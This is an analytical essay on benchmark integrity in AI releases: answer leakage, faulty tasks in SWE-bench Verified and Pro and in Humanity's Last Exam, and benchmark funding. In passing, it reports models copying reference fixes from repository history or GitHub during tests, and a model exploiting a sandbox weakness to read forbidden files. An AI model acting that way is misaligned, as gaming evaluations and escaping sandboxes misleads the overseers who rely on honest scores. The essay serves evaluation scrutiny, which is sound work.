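The researchers found the first kind by matching web addresses and the second by measuring the longest run of text shared by the page and the question. For the third, they had another AI model judge whether the page gave away the answer. On one of the question sets, the judge caught 83% of the cases human reviewers had found and raised no false alarms, so the counts are probably a little low.

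The agent opened a page with both question and answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but for only 2% of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When it found an answer this way, it was usually right. It scored 97.5% on most of the MedMCQA questions with such a leak, compared with 87.3% on the whole set.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no suspicious link came up (20.8%). But the agent saw the answer to only three of the questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The comparison also assumes that the questions without suspicious links are as hard as the rest, which seems doubtful. On MedQA, another benchmark,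 the agent scored higher on questions without suspicious links (92.8%) than on those with them (88.0%), perhaps because it searches more when a question is difficult. Web access raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 15.4% to 24.8%, and copied answers can account for only a small part of that gain.

Even if one agent rarely finds a benchmark's answers online, others may still find them often. Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to about 3% of the MedQA questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research, tested on a sample of 100 questions, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60.

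A lab can respond to such leaks by correcting its scores, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, the web-search test. Anthropic lowered four scores, including the multi-agent score for Opus 4.6, after an improved check found answers that the models had reached by unintended means. In the multi-agent runs, one copy of the model delegates research to others. The table combines the figures from Anthropic's cards for Opus and Sonnet.

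| Model and setup | Newly flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 8 correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 5 correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

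Marking a flagged answer wrong is simple but probably too harsh, since the models could often solve the question honestly when it was rerun. Rerunning is fairer but takes more compute. All four corrections are under one percentage point, but they cover only what the first check missed, so they don't show how often the models came across leaked answers overall. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring setup, so the scores for other setups may still include a few leaked answers.

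Anthropic also described its precautions for Humanity's Last Exam. It blocked a list of websites, had another Claude model read every transcript for signs that the tested model had found the exam online, and had people review the suspicious cases. The improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A reader can look for these steps in any lab's card. A published list of blocked sites is especially useful because outsiders can check it for missing sites.

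Answers may also be on the computer that runs the test, for example in a grading file or in records of earlier attempts. Putting them outside the model's working folder doesn't always stop the model from reading them. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and didn't say that the files contained test answers. The incident still shows why testers should keep answers on a separate machine and read the transcripts of surprisingly good runs.

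### Faulty tasks, and tests that labs keep anyway

A task is faulty if its official answer is wrong or its scoring rule rejects good work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected working solutions. These faults matter more as models improve. If 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that correctly solves 40% of the tasks loses about 4 points, while one that correctly solves all of them loses 10. A lab with a strong model may therefore be the first to notice the problem and to gain from dropping the test.

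A lab's decision to omit a benchmark is easier to trust when the lab names the fault and had complained about it earlier. Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's results on two of the three parts of τ²-bench but left out the airline part. It said that part's rules had loopholes, which it had described when it released its previous model, and that the benchmark's maintainers had not yet fixed them. Anthropic had thus complained before it had an Opus 4.6 score to protect. Labs can also switch to a corrected version of a test instead of dropping it. Fable 5.1's card, for example, reports results on CritPT-Corrected.

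Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known case of labs keeping a test despite its faults. FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI literature-search agent and human experts, and put the share of contradicted answers at about 29%. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit found peer-reviewed research to support only around 50% of the official answers, while another 20% or so depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later checked a health-related subset and put the error rate at about 18%. The exact figure depends on who is judging, but both rates are high.

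Ríos traces the errors to how the makers selected questions. They wanted questions that leading models would fail, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers, all 50 pass the filter, and models also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions. The exam then has 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, an error rate of 21%. The makers' review was too brief to catch many of the faulty questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

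These faults can change a model's overall score by at most about 3.7 points, because the audit covered 321 of the exam's 2,500 questions and 29% of those is about 93. That is well below the 11.4 points that separated the first and fifth models in Akhtar and colleagues' data. The other subjects may contain errors too, and errors will matter more as scores rise, but in 2025 a lab could reasonably believe that the exam still ranked models fairly well. A high score on the contradicted questions would also suggest that the official answers had leaked, because a model that reasons from the scientific literature should get those questions wrong.

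Over 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 came after the audit, and Baack and colleagues conclude from this that criticism of a benchmark's quality doesn't seem to affect its popularity much. But timing explains a good part of that figure. The exam came out in late January and the audit in late July, so if labs had mentioned the exam at a constant rate, about 47% of its 2025 mentions would have come after the audit.

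But labs usually take up a new test gradually. If the rate of mentions had risen in a straight line from zero, (180/341)², or 28%, of the mentions would have come before the audit and 72% after. The observed figure lies between these two estimates, so the audit may have had no effect or may have slowed adoption somewhat. The figure does rule out that labs abandoned the exam once they knew about the errors. A better test would compare, for labs that had already reported the exam by July, the share of their releases that mentioned it before and after the audit.

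Labs also had ordinary reasons to keep Humanity's Last Exam after the audit. Rivals were reporting it, older scores were available for comparison, and FutureHouse's vetted version covered only two subjects. Still, a lab that kept the exam is less credible if it later cites a similar error rate as its reason for dropping another test.

### A checklist for dropped tests

None of the following questions settles a lab's motive, but together they help to tell a measurement reason from a convenient one.

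- **When did the lab first complain?** A complaint counts for more if the lab made it before testing its new model, or while its own model was in the lead.
- **Can outsiders check the reason?** For saturation, a reader needs the scores and the number of tasks. For faulty tasks, a list of the affected ones is best.
- **Does the reason apply to this lab's model?** A tie among the top five does not excuse a model well below them.
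- **Have others dropped the test too?** A measurement problem should affect rivals and independent evaluators as well, though perhaps not at the same time.
- **Does the lab apply the same standard elsewhere?** It should not drop one test as saturated and advertise another on which every model scores 98%.
- **Could the lab have repaired the test?** It may be possible to block websites, leave out bad tasks or use a corrected edition.
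- **What replaced it?** A harder test of the same skill is reassuring. If the lab no longer reports that skill at all, the omission needs another explanation.
- **What do outside scores show?** If the new model does worse than its predecessor in an independent test, the lab had something to gain from the omission.

Anthropic's February card for Opus 4.6 has sections on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and BrowseComp, but its September card for Fable 5.1 has none of them. Anthropic released several models in between, so it may have dropped the tests before Fable 5.1.

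AIME 2025 is the easiest to explain, because Opus 4.6 had almost reached 100% and Anthropic had already expressed doubts about contamination. GPQA Diamond also passes most of the checks. In February, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 91.3% and 93.2% on its 198 questions, a gap of less than one standard error. By October, Artificial Analysis had retired both tests. Anthropic may also have had a convenient reason to drop GPQA Diamond, because safety filters had made the previous Fable model, Fable 5, refuse many of its science questions. But Anthropic could have avoided that problem by reporting a score for Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, so saturation is the more likely explanation.

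BrowseComp's removal is harder to explain. The best score in February was 86.6%, which left some room for improvement, and the corrections for leaked answers were small. Anthropic had not stopped reporting web search, which the September card still covers with Humanity's Last Exam and another test called DRACO. Humanity's Last Exam has known errors as well as leaked answers, and Anthropic still needed a list of blocked websites for it, so leaks alone don't explain why Anthropic kept that test and dropped BrowseComp. An independent BrowseComp score for Fable 5.1, from a tester who blocked the same sites, would show whether Anthropic had a weak result to hide.

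## A worked case: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In 2026, OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks in less than five months. In February it announced that it no longer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped to create, and advised other labs to use SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that advice. Each time, an Anthropic model had the top score, and OpenAI published an audit showing that many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

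### How a SWE-bench task works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each case, someone had reported a problem, called an issue, and a programmer had fixed it and added tests to check the fix. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. It doesn't see the programmer's solution (the reference fix) or the tests.

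The tester then runs two sets of hidden tests on the edited code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

The programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject others that work just as well. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complains that an option called "copy" has no effect. A model that sensibly repaired the option would fail, because the hidden test requires the code to issue a warning about it, in the exact words that the project's programmers settled on in a discussion the model never sees.

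### Why OpenAI built the Verified version

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track its models' ability to work on their own, which its safety policy treats as a possible source of risk. Some of the tasks were impossible, which made the models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious fault. Working with SWE-bench's makers, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

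GPT-4o, then an OpenAI flagship, scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks could explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had mainly removed impossible tasks. In the same post, OpenAI warned that models had probably been trained on some of the tasks, because the code was public.

### The February 2026 audit

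In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026). The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

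| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand details of the reference fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check features the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task with narrow tests, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function anything else fails. In one task with wide tests, the programmer had fixed three issues in a single change. The model gets the text of only one issue, but the tests check all three.

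In 2024, 82 such tasks each got past three reviewers, probably because the reviewers mostly had to imagine which good solutions a test might reject. Some faults only show up when a capable model writes such a solution. The later repair of Pro supports this explanation, because a study of failed runs found 39 suspect tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed.

If 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, a model that solves every sound task and no faulty one scores 418/500, or 83.6%. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently don't lower this ceiling. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 80.9%, about 14 tasks short. These figures gave OpenAI good reason to think that Verified had little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier, lower error rate of 5–10%, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

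Models soon scored above OpenAI's ceiling. The reference page *SWE-bench* lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. By July, Anthropic was reporting 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. That is 480 tasks, so even if Opus 5 solved all 418 sound ones, it also passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI had called faulty. Some of those must have been hard to pass rather than impossible. A model can sometimes guess the name a test expects or remember the answer, and the reviewers may have been too strict.

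### Evidence that models remembered the answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the reference fix and could vary its approach, while another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote an exact fix after a one-line hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of both the issue and the fix, including the line numbers.

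OpenAI published these examples but not how often each model succeeded. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports rates from an outside test in which models saw a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue. Every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases in which a model named only the right file or function, which it might sometimes infer from the fragments. Every model also recalled the fix or details of the tests for more than 18% of tasks, or over 90 of the 500, which is hard to explain without memory. That many tasks could account for the 62 faulty ones that Opus 5 passed, although the two groups may not overlap.

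### The move to Pro and the second audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because it found fewer and milder cases of memorization when it questioned models about that benchmark in the same way, and no model reproduced a complete fix. It conceded that Pro was not perfect and said that privately written tests, such as its own GDPval, would be better in the long run.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI labs, made SWE-bench Pro from newer and larger changes to 11 actively maintained projects. The reference fixes average 120 lines of new code across five files. People wrote a fuller description of each task. The top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

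OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the second audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to 8 July 2026, the week OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were found to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each task. That review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

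The faults were of four kinds: overly strict tests, instructions that left out something the tests required, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The last kind is important for understanding the scores.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best model had already passed about 587 tasks, or 80.3%, which is more than the 70% limit that a 30% fault rate seems to imply. If it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones.

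Part of the answer is that some faults make a task easier. When the tests check too little, an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group and the engineers 9.4%. Treating those tasks as passable raises the ceiling:

| Count of broken tasks | Ceiling if none can be passed | Ceiling if those with weak tests can be passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher: 200 | 72.6% | 76.7% |
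| Engineers: 249 | 65.9% | 75.4% |

This still leaves 26 to 36 tasks to explain. Lucky guesses at unstated requirements could account for some, as on Verified. Others may have been sound, since the two reviews didn't fully agree. There is also evidence that some models found the answers during the test.

### Outside audits of Pro

Datacurve, a startup, had checked Pro in May, two months before OpenAI's retraction. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and asked an AI judge whether each solution worked. Pro's tests accepted a wrong solution in 8.5% of runs and rejected a correct one in 24%. These errors therefore lowered scores about three times as often as they raised them.

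Datacurve also found that the test environment contained the project's full history, including the reference fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of their runs. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models looked it up in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

These figures could change a ranking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives Pro scores of 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Removing 18% of Opus 4.7's passes would leave it at 52.7%, behind GPT-5.4. This adjustment is probably too severe, because a model that copied an answer might have solved the task without copying. Anthropic may also have removed the history before its own runs. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the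 audit to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, on which GPT-5.5 came first.

The most thorough check came in October from Scale AI itself, working with another AI company, Reflection AI. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on suspected faults. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together two thirds of the original 731. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, so the two-thirds figure is not a count of tasks broken in OpenAI's sense. Unstated requirements, contradictory instructions and weak tests, which roughly match OpenAI's categories, account for 190 tasks, or 26%. This is close to the lower of OpenAI's two counts, and Scale AI had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own benchmark.

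The team also found that models could find answers online. One frontier model, which the paper doesn't name, had copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. If Opus 4.7 also still solved two thirds of the tasks it had passed by copying, its score would be about 60.5%, still ahead of GPT-5.4. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a separate project to repair Pro that found a larger effect. After the project blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

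On the repaired tasks, without internet access, Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5%. Their published scores on the old version were 79.2% and 64.6%, so the gap fell from 14.6 points to 3.9. Gaps always shrink as scores approach 100%, and Opus 5 was still clearly better, with 4 failures to GPT-5.6 Sol's 29, so the faults had exaggerated Anthropic's lead rather than created it.

The rest of Opus 5's lead probably came from passing many broken tasks that Sol failed. If 70% of the old tasks were sound and Sol solved 95.5% of those, it would have scored about 67% without passing any broken tasks, slightly more than it actually did. The same rough calculation gives Opus 5 about 70%, some 10 points below its published score. Opus 5 may have been better at guessing what the tests required, or it may have found or remembered answers.

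None of this means the labs misreported their results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran Pro itself and reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, as reported in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But it used the same faulty test, so its results have the same faults.

### What the other labs did

Anthropic reported Pro scores alongside Verified scores as early as Opus 4.5, three months before OpenAI recommended Pro. The Opus 4.5 system card also included a section on removing test material from training data. Anthropic continued to report both benchmarks after OpenAI's first audit.

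| Anthropic's system card | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 9 June | 95.5% and 95% | 80.3% and 80% |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 96.0%, in the text only | 79.2%, first row of the summary table |

(Press reports gave the 80.3% to Fable 5, but in the card it belongs to Mythos 5.)

Anthropic did check for memorization. Its April card has a subsection on contamination in SWE-bench, and its June card refers readers to an earlier card for its "memorization screening". The SWE-bench section of the July card mentions neither the screening nor OpenAI's audits. It still describes each Verified task as "verified by human engineers as solvable", five months after OpenAI disputed that for 82 of them.

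Anthropic's summary table in June had no Verified score for GPT-5.5, which fits OpenAI's decision to stop reporting Verified scores. On Pro, the table listed 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the launch post's paragraph on software engineering, however, Anthropic cited FrontierCode instead of any version of SWE-bench.

Sixteen days after OpenAI's retraction, Anthropic listed SWE-bench Pro first in its summary table for Opus 5, which led GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on that test. This choice is consistent with wanting to advertise the lead, or with wanting to keep results comparable with the previous card. But Anthropic also added DeepSWE to the table, and Sol led on that test by 72.7% to 68.8%. Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified from the table, which is easy to justify because its models were scoring around 95% on it.

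Google and the other labs are harder to trace. Anthropic's June table also lists a Verified score of 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Anthropic took from Google's own documents or a public leaderboard. The *SLR-Eval* survey helps little because its totals combine releases from before and after OpenAI's announcements. The adoption of DeepSWE is a clearer sign of change. It came out in May, and four major labs were reporting scores on it by early September.

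### Strategy or measurement?

The timing is consistent with a strategic motive. OpenAI dropped Verified while Opus 4.5 was in front and recommended Pro, on which its own GPT-5.4 would soon lead Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. Anthropic's best score on Pro then rose by 27 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, while OpenAI's rose by 7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retracted its recommendation in the same week that it launched Sol, which scored about 15 points below the leading model.

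Anthropic's lead on both occasions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic led on these tests for much of the period. Suppose it was ahead 80% of the time. If OpenAI picked its two dates without regard to the rankings, both would fall during an Anthropic lead 64% of the time, compared with 100% if OpenAI only left tests when it was behind. The coincidence therefore favours the strategic reading by about 1.6 to 1, which would raise a reader's confidence in it from 50% to 61%. The launch of Sol adds some support, but labs also tend to review their benchmarks when they prepare a launch.

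There is stronger evidence that OpenAI was responding to real measurement problems. It had warned about contamination in 2024, long before Opus 4.5 took the lead from it. Its first audit discredited a benchmark it had built and showed that its own model remembered answers, and after the second it publicly took back its advice. Most importantly, others confirmed the faults. Datacurve reported serious grading errors in Pro before OpenAI did, and Scale AI later repaired or removed about as many tasks as OpenAI's estimate implied.

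The two readings can both be true. A lab that is losing on a test has more reason to look for faults in it, and may find real ones. The published audit would then be accurate, but the choice of which benchmark to audit would be strategic. This seems the most likely account of Pro, though the public record doesn't establish it. For Verified, the measurement reading is more plausible on its own, because the best score was close to the apparent ceiling and contamination was widespread.

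Knowing when OpenAI began its audit of Pro would settle much of this. If the audit began before 7 April, when Anthropic published Mythos Preview's 77.8%, the loss of the lead can't have prompted it. If it began after OpenAI saw Sol's score, the strategic reading would be much stronger. OpenAI could also publish each model's results on only the tasks its reviewers judged sound, to show how much the broken ones had lowered its models' scores.

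An OpenAI audit of a test on which it was ahead would be even more telling, and DeepSWE was an obvious candidate that summer. *TestJack* (2026), an outside audit of coding benchmarks, found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) had underspecified instructions. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% for Pro, because *TestJack* counted a task if its instructions left out a requirement that most models that passed the task's tests had skipped. In the two DeepSWE tasks that it examined in detail, the instructions had two reasonable readings, and every solution it audited had passed the official tests. These findings gave OpenAI a reason to check DeepSWE, though they don't show that it marks good work wrong, as Pro did.

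## Finding out who made and paid for a benchmark

Companies now write more of the benchmarks in release announcements than universities do. Baack and colleagues checked the affiliations of the people behind the 231 benchmarks in their 2025 dataset and found 43.9% in industry and 39.0% in academia. Among benchmarks released in 2025 and highlighted by Western labs, the industry share was 64.5%. They also counted 36 benchmarks that a lab had wholly or partly created before reporting its own model's score on them. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

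Self-made benchmarks seem to be getting more common. About 19 of the 36 came out in 2025, so labs were involved in roughly 29% of that year's 65 new benchmarks but only 10% of the 166 older ones. Some of this increase may not be real, because the dataset covers only 2025 announcements and misses any older self-made test that a lab had already stopped promoting.

The authorship figures also have limits. They count people, not benchmarks, and a paper with hundreds of authors outweighs dozens of small ones. "Industry" covers frontier labs, companies that sell data to them and companies that buy their models, although these have different interests. An author's affiliation also doesn't show who paid for the work. A reader therefore has to look into each benchmark separately, and five questions cover most of what matters:

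- **Who wrote the tasks?** The writers decide what counts as good work.
- **Who paid?** A sponsor can influence which skills the test covers and when the results come out.
- **Who holds the answers?** A lab that has them could train on them, even by accident.
- **Who runs the test?** The tester chooses the harness and decides which results to publish.
- **Who sells what to whom?** A benchmark's maker may depend on the labs it ranks for revenue, or for early access to their models.

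### A lab's own test: GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 as a test of economically valuable work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI selected the tasks. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each, it took the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, and the result might be a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

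OpenAI grades a model by giving an expert two unlabeled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional in the expert's occupation. The expert ranks the two, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. OpenAI graded seven models this way on the 220 tasks it made public. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so if the experts made each one separately, the grading took nearly 14,000 hours of professional time, which few university groups could afford.

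OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as the best model, with wins or ties in 47.6% of its comparisons, and credited OpenAI's own GPT-5 with greater accuracy. OpenAI had also run Claude through Anthropic's app so that it could use Anthropic's new tools for creating files, which a lab trying to rig the contest is unlikely to have done. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, but this could have helped or hurt any of the models.

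OpenAI could still benefit from GDPval without having the top-scoring model, because a report that AI is approaching the quality of industry experts helps anyone who sells AI to offices. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, allow only one attempt, and leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. These choices make the test practical to run, but they probably raise every model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave a model less context.

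OpenAI also gained a head start, because it could learn from all 1,320 GDPval tasks while rivals had only the 220 public ones. The experts' comments showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, and prompting it to check its layouts raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. OpenAI then trained an experimental version of GPT-5 that did better on GDPval. This isn't cheating, since customers would welcome tidier documents too.

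Because the tasks are public, others can also run the test, which takes some control away from OpenAI. The evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) has tested models from several labs on GDPval tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published chess-style GDPval ratings of 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,542 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the usual chess scale, that gap means Fable 5.1 would win about 75% of comparisons between the two.

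OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra omits GDPval, a test that OpenAI built. Cost and unfamiliarity therefore don't explain the omission well, and it looks like selective reporting. But the table does include Artificial Analysis' overall index, on which Astra scored 61.2 to Fable 5.1's 65.7, so OpenAI didn't leave out every unfavorable result.

The same table relies heavily on tests that outsiders can't repeat. At least 11 of its roughly 40 rows come from tests that OpenAI labels as internal, says it built itself or puts its name on. Astra has the best score in all 11, but seven of them compare it only with OpenAI's previous model. It trails at least one Claude model on both FrontierCode rows and both Artificial Analysis indices, which come from outside companies. OpenAI may have built the internal tests around skills it had worked hard to improve, in which case the scores could be accurate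 and still give a lopsided picture.

### A funded outsider: FrontierMath

An outside organisation can write a benchmark with a lab's money. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its paper, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), presented hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. No model tested solved more than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

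Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. A contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered the dispute that January. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the solutions to all except 50.
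- Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI may not share the problems with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its role. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch.

OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, first wrote as if the held-out problems already existed. Glazer, its lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still preparing them and had not yet verified o3's score. At launch, the 25% score therefore came from OpenAI's own run on problems whose answers it had.

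Glazer believed that OpenAI had not trained on the answers, and OpenAI had little to gain from spoiling a test it had paid for. But a lab that can run a private test whenever it likes can benefit without training on it, by trying several training methods and keeping the one that produces the best score. Forum commenters pointed out that the verbal agreement might not cover this. Other labs had to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models.

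Branford and Kraft go further and argue that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, because Epoch AI kept the right to publish its own results and used it. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's April 2025 test than OpenAI had announced. An organisation that simply served its sponsor would have had reason not to publish that result. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because a different model version, harness or set of problems could also explain it.

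Withholding 50 solutions was a sensible but weak safeguard, because a lab could gain several points from its access without anyone being able to detect it. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. The standard error of the gap between that score and its score on the other 50 is √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50), or 6.7 points. The model would have to score below about 12% on the 50 for the gap to exceed two standard errors, the conventional threshold.

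Epoch AI withheld a larger share of Tier 4, a later set of even harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. OpenAI later announced a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remained after a revision. Astra therefore missed at most one of the withheld problems. If Epoch AI was still withholding those problems and their solutions, access to solutions can't explain such a high score.

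After the dispute, Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed for the right to disclose OpenAI's role. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make sponsorship public. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI provided funding and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

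OpenAI's funding doesn't explain these errors, which could lower any lab's score. They probably went unnoticed partly because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, which gave outside mathematicians little chance to find mistakes. Datacurve and OpenAI were both able to audit SWE-bench Pro, whose main task set is public, within a year.

The errors can also help check for leaks. Where the old official answer was wrong, a model that worked the problem out properly would usually give a different one. If OpenAI's earlier models gave the old wrong answers more often than equally strong rivals did, those models had probably seen the answer file. Epoch AI could make this comparison from its own test records without revealing any of the benchmark's problems.

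### Companies that sell data or rankings

Building benchmarks takes much the same skills as building training data, and people move between the two. Besiroglu has since left Epoch AI to help lead Mechanize, a startup that makes benchmarks and training data for AI developers.

Scale AI is the best-known company that both sells training data and makes benchmarks. It made SWE-bench Pro and, with the Center for AI Safety, Humanity's Last Exam. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training material, and publishes APEX, a benchmark of professional work. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, sells evaluations to labs whose models it ranks.

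Some companies that make benchmarks are large businesses. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion that October and Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

A data seller benefits when models do badly on its benchmark, because a low score suggests that labs need more of the expert data it sells. This gives the seller a reason to make tests hard, which is useful up to a point, but also a reason not to look closely at why models fail. Some of the difficulty of Humanity's Last Exam came from wrong official answers. A seller could also offer labs training tasks that closely resemble its test, and a lab that bought them could raise its score without seeing a test question.

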